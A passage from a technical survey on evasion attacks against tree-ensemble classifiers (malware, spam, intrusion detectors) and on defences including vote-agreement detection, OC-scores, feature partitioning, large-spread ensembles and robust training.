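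Conflicts between trees also become more useful to the defender. Suppose all 101 trees vote "malicious", 71 of them flip only if a certain feature rises, and the other 30 flip only if it falls. Raising the feature flips a majority of the trees, so the conflict doesn't protect a plain majority vote. But about 30% of the trees still vote "malicious", and no value of the feature brings that share down to 25%.

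Smutz and Stavrou tested the method on PDFrate, the forest that a genetic search also evaded. PDFrate uses 202 features of a PDF file's structure, such as the number of JavaScript objects. One version, Contagio, was trained on 10,000 documents from a public collection, and another, University, was trained on more than 100,000 documents. For ordinary data, they used 100,000 documents from a real network's web and email traffic, 273 of which were malicious.

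On this traffic, a plain majority vote of the University forest mislabelled 150 harmless documents as malicious. When the forest could also answer "uncertain", it called 55 harmless documents malicious and 455 uncertain, so an analyst would have 510 false alarms to check instead of 150. The Contagio forest produced 1,651 false alarms. Neither version gave any of the 273 malicious documents a clear "benign".

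The attacks came from two earlier studies. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) introduced Mimicus, a tool that adds decoy markers to a malicious file so that its features resemble those of a benign one. Mimicus imitates several benign files in this way and keeps the candidate that scores best on a copy of the detector. Maiorca and colleagues instead hid malicious content inside benign files. Each row of the table covers 100 malicious files.

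| Attack | Forest | "Benign" by plain majority | Clear "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicus, attacker knows the features | Contagio | 72 | 2 |
| Mimicus, also knows the training data | Contagio | 74 | 10 |
| Mimicus, also knows the type of classifier | Contagio | 95 | 33 |
| JavaScript added to a benign file | Contagio | 97 | 30 |
| JavaScript added to a benign file | University | 22 | 0 |
| Program embedded in a benign file | Contagio | 99 | 77 |
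| Program embedded in a benign file | University | 4 | 0 |
| Malicious PDF embedded in a benign one | Contagio | 100 | 93 |
| Malicious PDF embedded in a benign one | University | 100 | 81 |

The method caught most of the Mimicus files that a majority vote would have missed, but it did little against embedded PDFs. These were in a compressed part of the file that PDFrate doesn't unpack, so the features it extracted were mostly those of an ordinary document, and the trees largely agreed. Once Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden file, at least 97% of the trees in each forest classified it as malicious.

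A wider uncertain range catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The next table shows this trade-off for the University forest against the strongest Mimicus files from the Contagio experiment.

| Uncertain range | Harmless documents in the range | Attacks given a clear "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 84 of 100 |
| 35–65% | 0.26% | 12 |
| 25–75% | 0.46% | 7 |
| 15–85% | 0.83% | 6 |
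| 10–90% | 1.27% | 0 |

Smutz and Stavrou also asked what kind of diversity makes an ensemble disagree under attack. They replaced the trees with 100 support vector machines and tested them on two sets of 100 evasive files that Mimicus had generated to attack a single support vector machine. When each machine was trained on a random part of the data with every feature, the ensemble classified every evasive file as clearly benign. When each was trained on all the data with a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged or recognised 99 files in one set and 92 in the other. At 12.5% of the features, these numbers fell to 5 and 1, so the protection depended on careful tuning. They found no similar need to tune their random forests, though they didn't study this systematically.

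### Comparing leaf combinations

Even when a large majority of trees vote for the same class, an input can reach an unusual combination of leaves. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) looks for such inputs with the OC-score, named for "output configuration", the paper's term for a combination of leaves.

1. Run the correctly classified training examples through the ensemble and store their leaf combinations, in a separate list for each class.
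2. For a new input, find the predicted class and the leaf combination.
3. Compare this combination with every stored one of the predicted class, and count the trees whose leaves differ.
4. The smallest count is the score. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, withhold the prediction.

With $\ell_k(x)$ for the leaf that input $x$ reaches in tree $k$, and $R$ for the stored combinations of the predicted class, the score is

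$$s(x)=\min_{o\in R}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\,[\ell_k(x)\neq o_k].$$

Take a spam filter with five trees and three stored legitimate messages. The numbers identify leaves, and every leaf in the table votes "legitimate".

| Message | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Stored 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Stored 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
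| New, ordinary | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New, altered spam | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The ordinary message differs from the second stored one only in tree 5. The altered spam differs from its nearest matches in three trees, so a threshold of 2 would flag it. Mutual-agreement analysis would miss it because its vote is unanimous.

Even a small ensemble can have many unusual leaf combinations. On a housing dataset with 8 features and about 20,600 examples, a boosted ensemble of 8 trees had 385,214 possible combinations, most of which can't occur in the training data.

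Devos and colleagues also prove that inputs with rare combinations have higher scores on average. However, the theorem assumes most of what a defender would want to know, namely that evasions use rare combinations whose near neighbours are also rare. It also assumes that no two tests in the ensemble are identical, but ordinary forests often repeat thresholds. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

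The experiments covered eight datasets, with ensembles of 50 to 100 trees. For each ensemble, Devos and colleagues generated 500 evasions with each of four attacks and mixed them with 2,000 ordinary test inputs. The exact attack and LT-Attack search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the ensemble usually gets their examples wrong by a narrow margin. Veritas and Cube produce more confident misclassifications.

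The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen evasion scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. "Narrow margin" ranks inputs by $1-|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the ensemble's predicted probability. This is one minus Smutz and Stavrou's agreement measure, with the probability in place of the vote share, so the comparison is also a later test of their idea. The local outlier factor is a general method for finding unusual records that uses only the features.

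| Detection score | Boosted, small changes | Boosted, confident errors | Forest, small changes | Forest, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Narrow margin | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

A narrow margin is the better sign of an attacker who made the smallest possible change. Against confident errors it is much weaker, while the OC-score works about equally well on both. The outlier detector's poor results suggest that most evasions look like ordinary records until one examines which leaves they reach. (There may be other traces as well. The few features that evasions tend to change, which Cascioli and colleagues used to speed up attacks, might also help a defender to recognise them.)

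### Boosted trees without equal votes

The trees in a boosted ensemble do not cast equal votes, and the predicted probability is a poor substitute for the vote share. XGBoost assigns a very high probability to one class for most ordinary inputs, which makes the smallest evasions easy to spot, but a somewhat larger change can produce an equally high probability for the wrong class.

The OC-score avoids the problem by counting leaves instead of adding their values. It treats a new leaf as equally suspicious in an influential tree and a nearly irrelevant one, which can also be a weakness. In the earlier example of three trees that add scores, lowering the single feature from 11 to 10 changed only one tree's leaf and flipped the prediction. Every input with a value of 10 or less reaches the same combination of leaves, so the evasion's score is zero if the training data contain a correctly classified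 negative example in that range.

With many features, an evasion is more likely to combine leaves that don't normally occur together. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022), an earlier version of the study, compared evasions with random changes that altered the same number of features and had the same L∞ size. The evasions changed which leaf the example reached in many more trees, but the difference was smaller on datasets with few features.

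### Honest but unusual inputs

Trees also disagree about difficult inputs that nobody has altered. In Breiman's diabetes forest, the individual trees were wrong about a third of the time, so the vote for a typical patient was probably close to the uncertain range, and many votes would have fallen inside it. The method suits PDFrate because its trees agree almost completely on ordinary documents.

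Smutz and Stavrou reply that these inputs are the ones worth examining further, and the most useful ones to add to the training data. The Contagio forest flagged 200 of 10,000 further documents from the same network as uncertain or malicious. Adding those 200 to the training set, with correct labels, cut the false alarms on the main test from 1,651 to 221, while adding all 10,000 cut them to 187. (The uncertain rate of 0.2% in the paper's conclusion matches the forest retrained with all 10,000. The original Contagio forest was uncertain about 1.6% of documents.) After either kind of retraining, though, 14 of the 273 malicious documents received just under half the votes and were caught only because they fell in the uncertain range.

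False alarms were more common with Android apps. Smutz and Stavrou trained a forest on the data used for Drebin, a malware detector with a linear classifier, and withheld one family of malware at a time from training. On average, the forest flagged 83% of the withheld family as uncertain or malicious, while Drebin recognised 51%. But on the standard test the forest also flagged 4.9% of harmless apps, compared with about 1% for Drebin, so part of its advantage came from raising more alarms. Withholding families also tests detection of unfamiliar malware, not of inputs altered to deceive the classifier.

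The OC-score's false alarms are harder to judge because an AUC doesn't fix a threshold. Half the inputs in the 2023 tests were evasions, far more than most systems would see. If one input in 1,000 is an evasion, a detector that catches 95% of evasions and flags 1% of ordinary inputs raises more than ten false alarms for each evasion it catches. Devos and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that choosing a threshold may be difficult in practice.

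A later comparison on network traffic gave mixed results. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested how accurately several defences labelled traffic as an attack or benign, using equal numbers of altered and unaltered records. The OC-score was 97% and 98% accurate on two datasets, but only 50% and 56% accurate on the other two, where its false-positive rates were 67% and 26%. They had tuned the threshold for each dataset. On the dataset with the 67% rate, the best threshold was a single leaf, and the attacker could change each feature by only 0.0001 of its range. Perhaps such small changes sent records to different leaves in too few trees to be detected.

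Their own detector, Iceman, scored at least 98% on all four. It stores regions around known examples where the ensemble gives the wrong answer, and flags inputs that fall in or near them. But they used the same verification program to find these regions and to generate some of the attacks, which may have favoured Iceman. Iceman was also 5 to 115 times faster than the OC-score, which they ran with every stored example. In the 2023 study, keeping only a tenth of the examples cut the OC-score's running time by 97% on one large dataset and hardly affected detection.

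### Changing the input until the vote is lopsided

An attacker who knows about the uncertain range can push the input further past the decision boundary. The exact attack of Kantchelian and colleagues needs only an added requirement that the ensemble's output pass zero by a chosen margin, and Veritas can do this without modification.

The 2022 experiments give some idea of how much larger an evasion must be to make the trees agree. For each ensemble, Devos and colleagues found the median minimal perturbation under L∞, then let Veritas make changes of up to twice and five times that size. On a speech dataset with five features, the average agreement, computed from the predicted probability, was 0.98 for ordinary inputs and 0.32 for the smallest evasions. When changes of up to five times the median were allowed, it rose to 0.99, so the evasions looked slightly more trustworthy than ordinary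 inputs.

A tiny change can still be tiny when multiplied by five. The table shows the size of the changes on four datasets, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Boosted, median | Boosted, five times | Forest, median | Forest, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web spam | 0.0014 | 0.007 | 0.0041 | 0.021 |
| HIGGS | 0.0051 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| Digits 2 or 4 | 0.032 | 0.16 | 0.0098 | 0.049 |
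| Speech | 0.032 | 0.16 | 0.056 | 0.28 |

The table lists how much change the attacker was allowed, not the minimum needed, so a lopsided vote may take a smaller change than the table suggests. In some cases it takes a larger one. On the digits and ijcnn1 datasets, a narrow margin still revealed most evasions of the random forests when the allowance was five times the median. Conflicts between trees may be part of the reason, but the experiment didn't test for this.

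The OC-score held up against these larger changes, which moved even more trees to new leaves. But none of the attacks in either study tried to keep the score low. An attacker who can read the trees could do so with the exact solver, which already has a variable for every leaf. Choose a training example of the wrong class, and let $l_k$ be 1 if the altered input reaches the same leaf as that example in tree $k$, and 0 otherwise. The constraint

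$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} l_k \ \ge\ K-t$$

then keeps the score at or below $t$. The attacker can repeat the search for each example and keep the smallest change. If the stored examples are secret, similar data might serve instead. As $t$ approaches zero, the altered input has to share nearly all its leaves with a real example of the other class, which probably takes a much larger change. How much larger depends on how close the two classes lie, and neither study measured it.

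## Training ensembles so that one change flips few trees

Ordinary training does not account for how many trees one change to the input can flip, and trees that share a threshold may all flip together. Some training methods limit how many trees can react to the same change, and others place the thresholds where the attacker's changes cannot cross them.

### Disjoint sets of features

The simplest way to keep one change from affecting several trees is to train the trees on different features. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) describes feature-partitioned forests, which are meant to resist an L0 attacker who can change up to $b$ features by any amount.

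1. Divide the features at random into $2b+1$ sets of about the same size.
2. Train one tree on each set, without showing it any other features.
3. If this group of trees predicts no better than always choosing the most common class, discard it and divide the features again.
4. Repeat for $r$ rounds and let all the trees vote.

In each round, every feature belongs to only one tree, so changing $b$ features affects at most $b$ of the $2b+1$ trees. Over $r$ rounds, the attacker can affect at most $rb$ of the $r(2b+1)$ trees, always a minority. With $b = 2$ and 20 rounds, the forest has 100 trees, and at least 60 of them output the same prediction before and after the attack.

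Some of those 60 answers may have been wrong from the start, so the prediction can still change. Suppose $w$ trees are wrong before the attack and the attacker changes $k$ features. At most $rk$ more trees can become wrong, so the majority stays correct if $w + rk < r(2b+1)/2$. Dividing by the number of trees gives a limit on the share that can be wrong beforehand:

$$\frac{w}{r(2b+1)} < \frac12-\frac{k}{2b+1}.$$

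| $b$ | Sets of features | Limit if one feature changes | Limit if two features change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16.7% | no guarantee |
| 2 | 5 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 7 | 35.7% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 11 | 40.9% | 31.8% |

The forest of 100 trees with $b = 2$ can withstand a change to one feature if at most 29 trees are already wrong, and a change to two features if at most 9 are. Dividing the features into smaller groups raises these limits, but each tree then has fewer features to learn from and will probably be wrong more often.

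Calzavara and colleagues measured this trade-off on a spam dataset with 57 features, using ensembles of about 100 trees. They checked every change that could affect the trees, so the accuracies under attack are exact. The table includes an older method, random subspaces, which gives each tree a random fifth of the features, so trees can share features.

| Ensemble | No attack | One feature changed | Two features changed |
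|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Random subspaces | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Partitioned, $b = 1$ | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Partitioned, $b = 2$ | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Partitioned, $b = 3$ | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Partitioned, $b = 5$ | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

An attacker who changed two features cut the ordinary forest's accuracy from 96% to 18%. The forest partitioned for $b = 5$ kept 77% accuracy, but it was 10 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary forest when nobody attacked. Part of its advantage under attack may come from tree size, because the ordinary trees could grow freely and the partitioned forest's trees had at most 8 leaves.

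The guarantee seems to add little. With $b = 2$, each partitioned tree is trained on a fifth of the features, as with random subspaces, so the main difference is that trees in the same round never share a feature. Avoiding this overlap raised accuracy by 1 or 2 percentage points on the spam data, and by at most 2 on the wine and breast cancer datasets. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from using small trees and spreading them across the features, whether or not their features overlap.

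The method also needs many informative features. The wine dataset has only 13, so with $b = 5$, nine of the eleven trees in each round are trained on only one feature each. For distinguishing two handwritten digits, where each image has 784 pixels, Calzavara and colleagues could guarantee reasonable accuracy even against an attacker who changes more than 20 pixels.

They obtain such guarantees by counting trees instead of searching for attacks. For each feature, they count the correct trees that test it on the input's path to a leaf. They count trees that can be affected only by raising the feature separately from those that can be affected only by lowering it, because the attacker can't do both. If the $k$ largest compatible counts plus the trees already wrong total less than half the forest, no attack exists. On the breast-cancer data with $b = 3$, this method proved 87.6% of test inputs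 safe from changes to two features, while the exact figure was 90.0%. *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the study, reports that running the exact search only on inputs the count can't prove safe can make an evaluation 10 to 100 times faster.

Feature partitioning gives no guarantee under L∞, because an attacker who can shift every feature slightly can affect every tree. Trees from the same round also share no features, so the changes needed to flip one don't conflict with those needed to flip another.

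### Thresholds kept far apart

Large-spread ensembles extend the idea to attackers who can change every feature by a limited amount. They keep the thresholds of different trees on any one feature more than twice the attacker's budget apart. Under L0, a feature can move any distance, so the condition holds only if no two trees share a feature, as in a single round of feature partitioning.

Attacks on different trees use different features, so an attacker can combine them without interference. Calzavara and colleagues used this property in 2023 to check the robustness of a voting ensemble exactly.

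1. In each tree, find the smallest change that reaches a leaf with the wrong label. If the tree is already wrong, this distance is zero.
2. If fewer than half of the trees have such a leaf within the budget, no attack exists.
3. Otherwise, sort the distances and take the smallest ones, just enough for a wrong majority.
4. Combine these distances and compare the result with the budget. Under L∞ the combined size is the largest of them, under L0 and L1 it is their sum, and under L2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares.

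For example, suppose four of five trees have attacks of size 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, each on a different feature, and the fifth has none. The attacker needs to flip three trees, so the smallest combined attack has size 0.6 under L∞, 0.7 under L2 and 1.1 under L1. With a budget of 1, an attack exists under L∞ and L2 but not under L1.

The first step visits each of the ensemble's $N$ nodes once and updates the distance to the current box at each one. Sorting the distances of $m$ trees takes about $m \log m$ steps, so the whole check takes $O(N + m\log m)$ time. An ensemble of 101 trees with 6 levels of tests has at most 12,827 nodes, and checking it takes a fraction of a second.

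Calzavara and colleagues couldn't build a large-spread ensemble just by picking trees from an ordinary forest, because any two trees had thresholds too close together. They also proved that finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore picks trees greedily and moves their thresholds.

1. Train an ordinary forest several times larger than needed, and keep one tree at random.
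2. From the remaining trees, take the one that has thresholds too close to those of the kept trees on the fewest features.
3. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, draw a random distance. Lower the smaller threshold by this distance and raise the larger one by the same amount.
4. Repeat step 3 as needed, since moving a threshold can bring it too close to another one. If conflicts remain after a set number of attempts, discard the new tree.
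5. Return to step 2 until the ensemble is large enough or no trees are left.

With a budget of 0.015, thresholds must be more than 0.03 apart, so 0.50 and 0.51 are too close. Moving each away from the other by a randomly chosen distance of 0.02 puts them at 0.48 and 0.53. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, the 0.03 minimum leaves room for thresholds from at most 34 trees. A budget of 0.3 would leave room for only two.

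Calzavara and colleagues can also build larger ensembles by dividing the features into groups, training a smaller large-spread ensemble on each group, and merging the results. Trees from different groups share no features, so their thresholds can't be too close.

The next table shows their 2023 results for ensembles of 101 trees with up to 6 levels, at the largest L∞ budget tested on each dataset. The ranges cover inputs that the verifier for ordinary forests couldn't decide within one second.

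| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: under attack | Large-spread: accuracy | Large-spread: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts or dresses | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Digits 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Malware (REWEMA) | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Adversarial accuracy rose on all four datasets, but the effect on accuracy without an attack varied widely. On the digits, the large-spread ensemble was at least 22 percentage points more accurate under attack and no less accurate without an attack. On web spam, its accuracy rose by one point under attack but fell by nine points without an attack. A smaller large-spread ensemble of 25 trees with 4 levels did better on web spam, with an accuracy of 0.89 and an adversarial accuracy of 0.85, probably because fewer thresholds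 had to move.

Checking the large-spread digit ensemble on the whole test set took 129 seconds and used 0.03 GB of memory. SILVA, an exact L∞ verifier for ordinary ensembles, took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest. With a limit of one minute and 64 GB per input, it left 190 inputs undecided. Raising the time limit to ten minutes reduced that number to 166. The two programs checked different models, so the difference reflects both the faster algorithm and the restricted ensemble.

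In 2024, Calzavara and colleagues built the spacing into the training of boosted trees instead of moving thresholds afterwards. Once a tree uses a threshold, their version of LightGBM prevents later trees from using thresholds too close to it on the same feature. This can make a feature unavailable to all later trees and can eventually stop the training. The restriction did not reduce accuracy under L∞, to two decimal places, and reduced it by at most 3 percentage points under L0 and L1. They suggest that boosting copes better with the restriction because each tree is trained to compensate for the weaknesses of earlier ones.

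The table shows the results at the largest budget for each norm. The ordinary models' verifiers had ten seconds per input.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: under attack | Large-spread: accuracy | Large-spread: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts or dresses | L∞, 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.47–0.89 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| T-shirts or dresses | L0, 3 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
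| T-shirts or dresses | L1, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Digits 2 or 6 | L∞, 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Digits 2 or 6 | L0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.65 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Digits 2 or 6 | L1, 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Web spam | L∞, 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.61–0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Web spam | L0, 3 | 0.99 | unknown | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Web spam | L1, 0.004 | 0.99 | unknown | 0.96 | 0.89 |

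These results are weaker evidence of greater robustness than those for voting ensembles. Across all the budgets tested under L∞, the large-spread model was certainly more robust in four of nine comparisons. In the other five, the range for the ordinary model was too wide to tell which was more robust. The ordinary model did better in two of the results on clothing images, and Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to the large-spread models being noticeably smaller.

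The gain in verification speed was also uneven. For 500 clothing images at the largest L∞ budget, SILVA took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble, while the large-spread check took 4 seconds on an ensemble of the same size. On the digits, both took 3 seconds at that budget, and at the smallest budget SILVA was faster, taking 1 second while the large-spread check took 13. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, but it's another sign that the worst-case hardness of verifying ordinary ensembles is a poor guide to how hard a particular trained model is to verify.

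### Why robustness rose when conflicts disappeared

The large-spread voting ensembles of 2023 were harder to fool, even though attacks on their different trees never conflict within the attacker's budget. Such conflicts can only help a voting ensemble, so their absence might be expected to make it easier to fool.

By the earlier bound for voting, a forest's minimal perturbation is at least $r_{(k)}$, the $k$-th smallest distance among its correct trees, where $k$ is the number of trees that must flip. Under L∞, conflicts can raise the minimal perturbation above $r_{(k)}$. In a large-spread ensemble the two are equal, at least up to the budget. So if a large-spread ensemble withstands attacks at a budget that defeats an ordinary forest, its $r_{(k)}$ must be larger than the forest's, either because individual trees are harder to flip or because more of them must flip.

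Spacing thresholds apart in a large-spread ensemble prevents trees from failing together as well as from conflicting. Suppose all 101 trees of a forest classify a message correctly, but 60 would flip if the number of links fell from 6 to 5. An attacker could reverse the vote with that one change. In a large-spread ensemble, the same change can flip at most one tree, so the attacker needs thresholds within reach on at least 51 different features. Trees trained on the same data usually respond to a feature in the same direction, so preventing joint failures probably matters more than losing the protection that conflicts provide.

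Large-spread training also changes which features the trees rely on. Calzavara and colleagues found that on the malware data, ordinary forests relied heavily on a few numerical features, while large-spread ensembles relied more on categorical and ordinal ones. On web spam, the large-spread ensembles relied less on features whose values cluster near zero and more on features with scattered values, where small changes cross fewer thresholds. The adversarial accuracies fit this explanation. At the largest budget, the large-spread malware ensemble of 101 trees scored 0.88 under L1, L2 and L∞ alike, and the one for web spam scored 0.82 or 0.83. If many thresholds had been close to the feature values, the L∞ attacker, who can change every feature by the full budget, should have done much better than the L1 attacker.

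Moving the thresholds may also have helped by removing, as a side effect, some tests that an attacker could have exploited. In a digit model, many thresholds are close to 0 or 1, and pushing two of them apart could move one below 0 or above 1, where no valid image can cross it. Dividing the features into groups also spreads the trees across more features, as in a feature-partitioned forest.

The comparison with ordinary forests changes all of these at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A more informative experiment would apply the same random shifts without enforcing the spacing, or use the same feature groups without the shifts.

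### Training on attacked examples

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues tried adversarial boosting on images of the digits 2 and 6. Before adding each tree, they generated new attacks on the ensemble, then trained the new tree to classify the attacked images correctly. This method doesn't restrict features or thresholds.

1. For each training image, use the fast greedy attack to change up to 28 of the 784 pixels, making the current ensemble's margin as small as possible.
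2. Add the altered images to the original ones, with their correct labels.
3. Train the next tree on this doubled set, then generate new attacks against the enlarged ensemble.

The limit is 28 pixels, the number on the image's diagonal, which is too few to make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. Whenever an attack can make many of the existing trees fail together, the next tree is trained to counter it.

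The hardened model had 1,000 trees, like the original, but Kantchelian and colleagues had to increase the depth from 4 to 6 to keep the error acceptable. The test error then fell slightly, from 0.25% to 0.20%. Under L0, the model resisted larger changes than any of the seven models in their comparison, including the support vector machine that had ranked first. Under L1, L2 and L∞, however, it was significantly easier to evade than the original boosted model.

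The hardened model was harder to search than the original. The exact solver hadn't finished after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues started it from an evasion found by the greedy attack and reported the best result after an hour. These results are upper bounds on the minimal perturbation, so the gain in robustness under L0 may be smaller than it appears, while the losses under the other three norms are real and may be larger.

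Kantchelian and colleagues don't explain why hardening against one kind of change made the others easier. A likely reason is that L0 ignores how far a feature moves, so the training makes the prediction depend on many pixels but doesn't push thresholds away from the data. For example, a single stump whose threshold is 0.5 away flips when one pixel changes by just over 0.5, while a unanimous vote among 101 stumps that each test a different pixel, with thresholds 0.005 away, flips only when 51 pixels change, but each by just over 0.005.

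| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stump, threshold 0.5 away | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 101 stumps, thresholds 0.005 away | 51 | 0.255 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

The vote is 51 times as hard to fool under L0 but 100 times easier under L∞. The hardened model's deeper trees can also hold more thresholds, some of which may lie close to the data.

In 2021, Calzavara and colleagues pointed out two other limitations of adversarial boosting. Generating new attacks in every round is too slow for large datasets, and the training attacks may not resemble those the model later faces. In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev tried a simpler method, retraining on Square Attack examples, and had mixed results even against the same attack.

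### Choosing splits by their worst case

Robust splitting puts the attacker into the choice of each threshold. Instead of scoring a split on the training examples where they are, a robust algorithm assumes that an attacker can move every example by up to the budget $\varepsilon$, and chooses the split with the smallest loss after the most harmful moves:

$$\min_{j,\eta}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i \text{loss}\big(y_i,\ \text{side of } \eta \text{ on which } x_{ij}+\delta_{ij} \text{ falls}\big).$$

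Here $j$ is the feature, $\eta$ the threshold, and $\delta_i$ the change to example $i$. Under L∞, only examples within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can change sides.

Suppose a feature has the values 0.10, 0.20 and 0.48 for three legitimate messages, and 0.52, 0.80 and 0.90 for three spam messages. A threshold at 0.50 separates them perfectly, but an attacker who can change the feature by up to 0.1 can move the messages at 0.48 and 0.52 across it, leaving four of the six correctly classified. A threshold at 0.35 misclassifies the message at 0.48, but the attacker can't move any message across it, so five of the six stay correct. A robust training algorithm therefore chooses 0.35 instead of the 0.50 an ordinary one would choose.

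Several algorithms use this idea, and Calzavara and colleagues describe how they differ. The robust trees Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 only approximate the attacker's best response. TREANT, from 2020, minimises the loss under attack without this approximation and ensures that no new split increases the loss of the whole tree. GROOT, from 2021, trains much faster because it uses a formula to calculate how badly an attacker could mix the classes on the two sides of a split. Meta-Silvae, also from 2021, evolves trees with a genetic algorithm and scores their robustness with a formal verifier.

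TREANT trains each tree separately, so it doesn't account for how attacks on different trees interact. A voting forest still benefits, because no allowed change can reverse the vote if more than half of the trees are individually robust on an input. Boosted trees have no such guarantee, so a robust boosting algorithm has to account for the sum of their scores. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* handles this sum exactly for stumps and uses the per-tree bound for deeper trees.

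Robust training can work against far larger perturbations than those used to test large-spread ensembles. On the digits 2 and 6, the robustly boosted trees of 2019 had an adversarial accuracy of 96.2% against L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, while the best large-spread ensemble scored 97% against perturbations of up to only 0.03. Large-spread training is mainly meant to make verification fast, and Calzavara and colleagues suggest combining it with robust training.

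Results on digits are probably close to a best case, because most pixels are nearly black or white, which leaves a wide gap between the two values for thresholds. Robust boosting helped much less on the diabetes data. Thresholds in the middle of a gap also protect only against changes up to a certain size, and an attacker who can change pixels by 0.5 could cross many of the robust digit model's thresholds at once.

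Changing the labels of a trained tree's leaves can also make the tree more robust, without moving its thresholds. Vos and Verwer proposed this kind of relabelling in 2022. Suppose a tree has thresholds at 0.45 and 0.50 on one feature and labels only the values between them as spam. The training data contain legitimate messages at 0.40, 0.42 and 0.55 and one spam message at 0.47. The tree classifies all four correctly, but an attacker who can shift the feature by up to 0.06 can flip every one. If the middle leaf's label changes to legitimate, the tree misclassifies the spam message, but no attack can flip the other three. Ordinary accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and adversarial accuracy rises from zero to 75%.

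Finding the best labels for a whole tree is a graph problem. Each training example becomes a node, and an edge joins two examples of different classes if the attacker could move both into the same leaf. No labelling can protect both examples joined by an edge, so the task is to give up as few examples as possible while leaving no edges among the rest. Because every edge joins a legitimate message to a spam message, known algorithms can solve this problem in polynomial time. Each leaf then takes the class of the remaining examples that can reach it. In the example, the spam message has an edge to each of the three legitimate ones, so giving it up removes all the edges.
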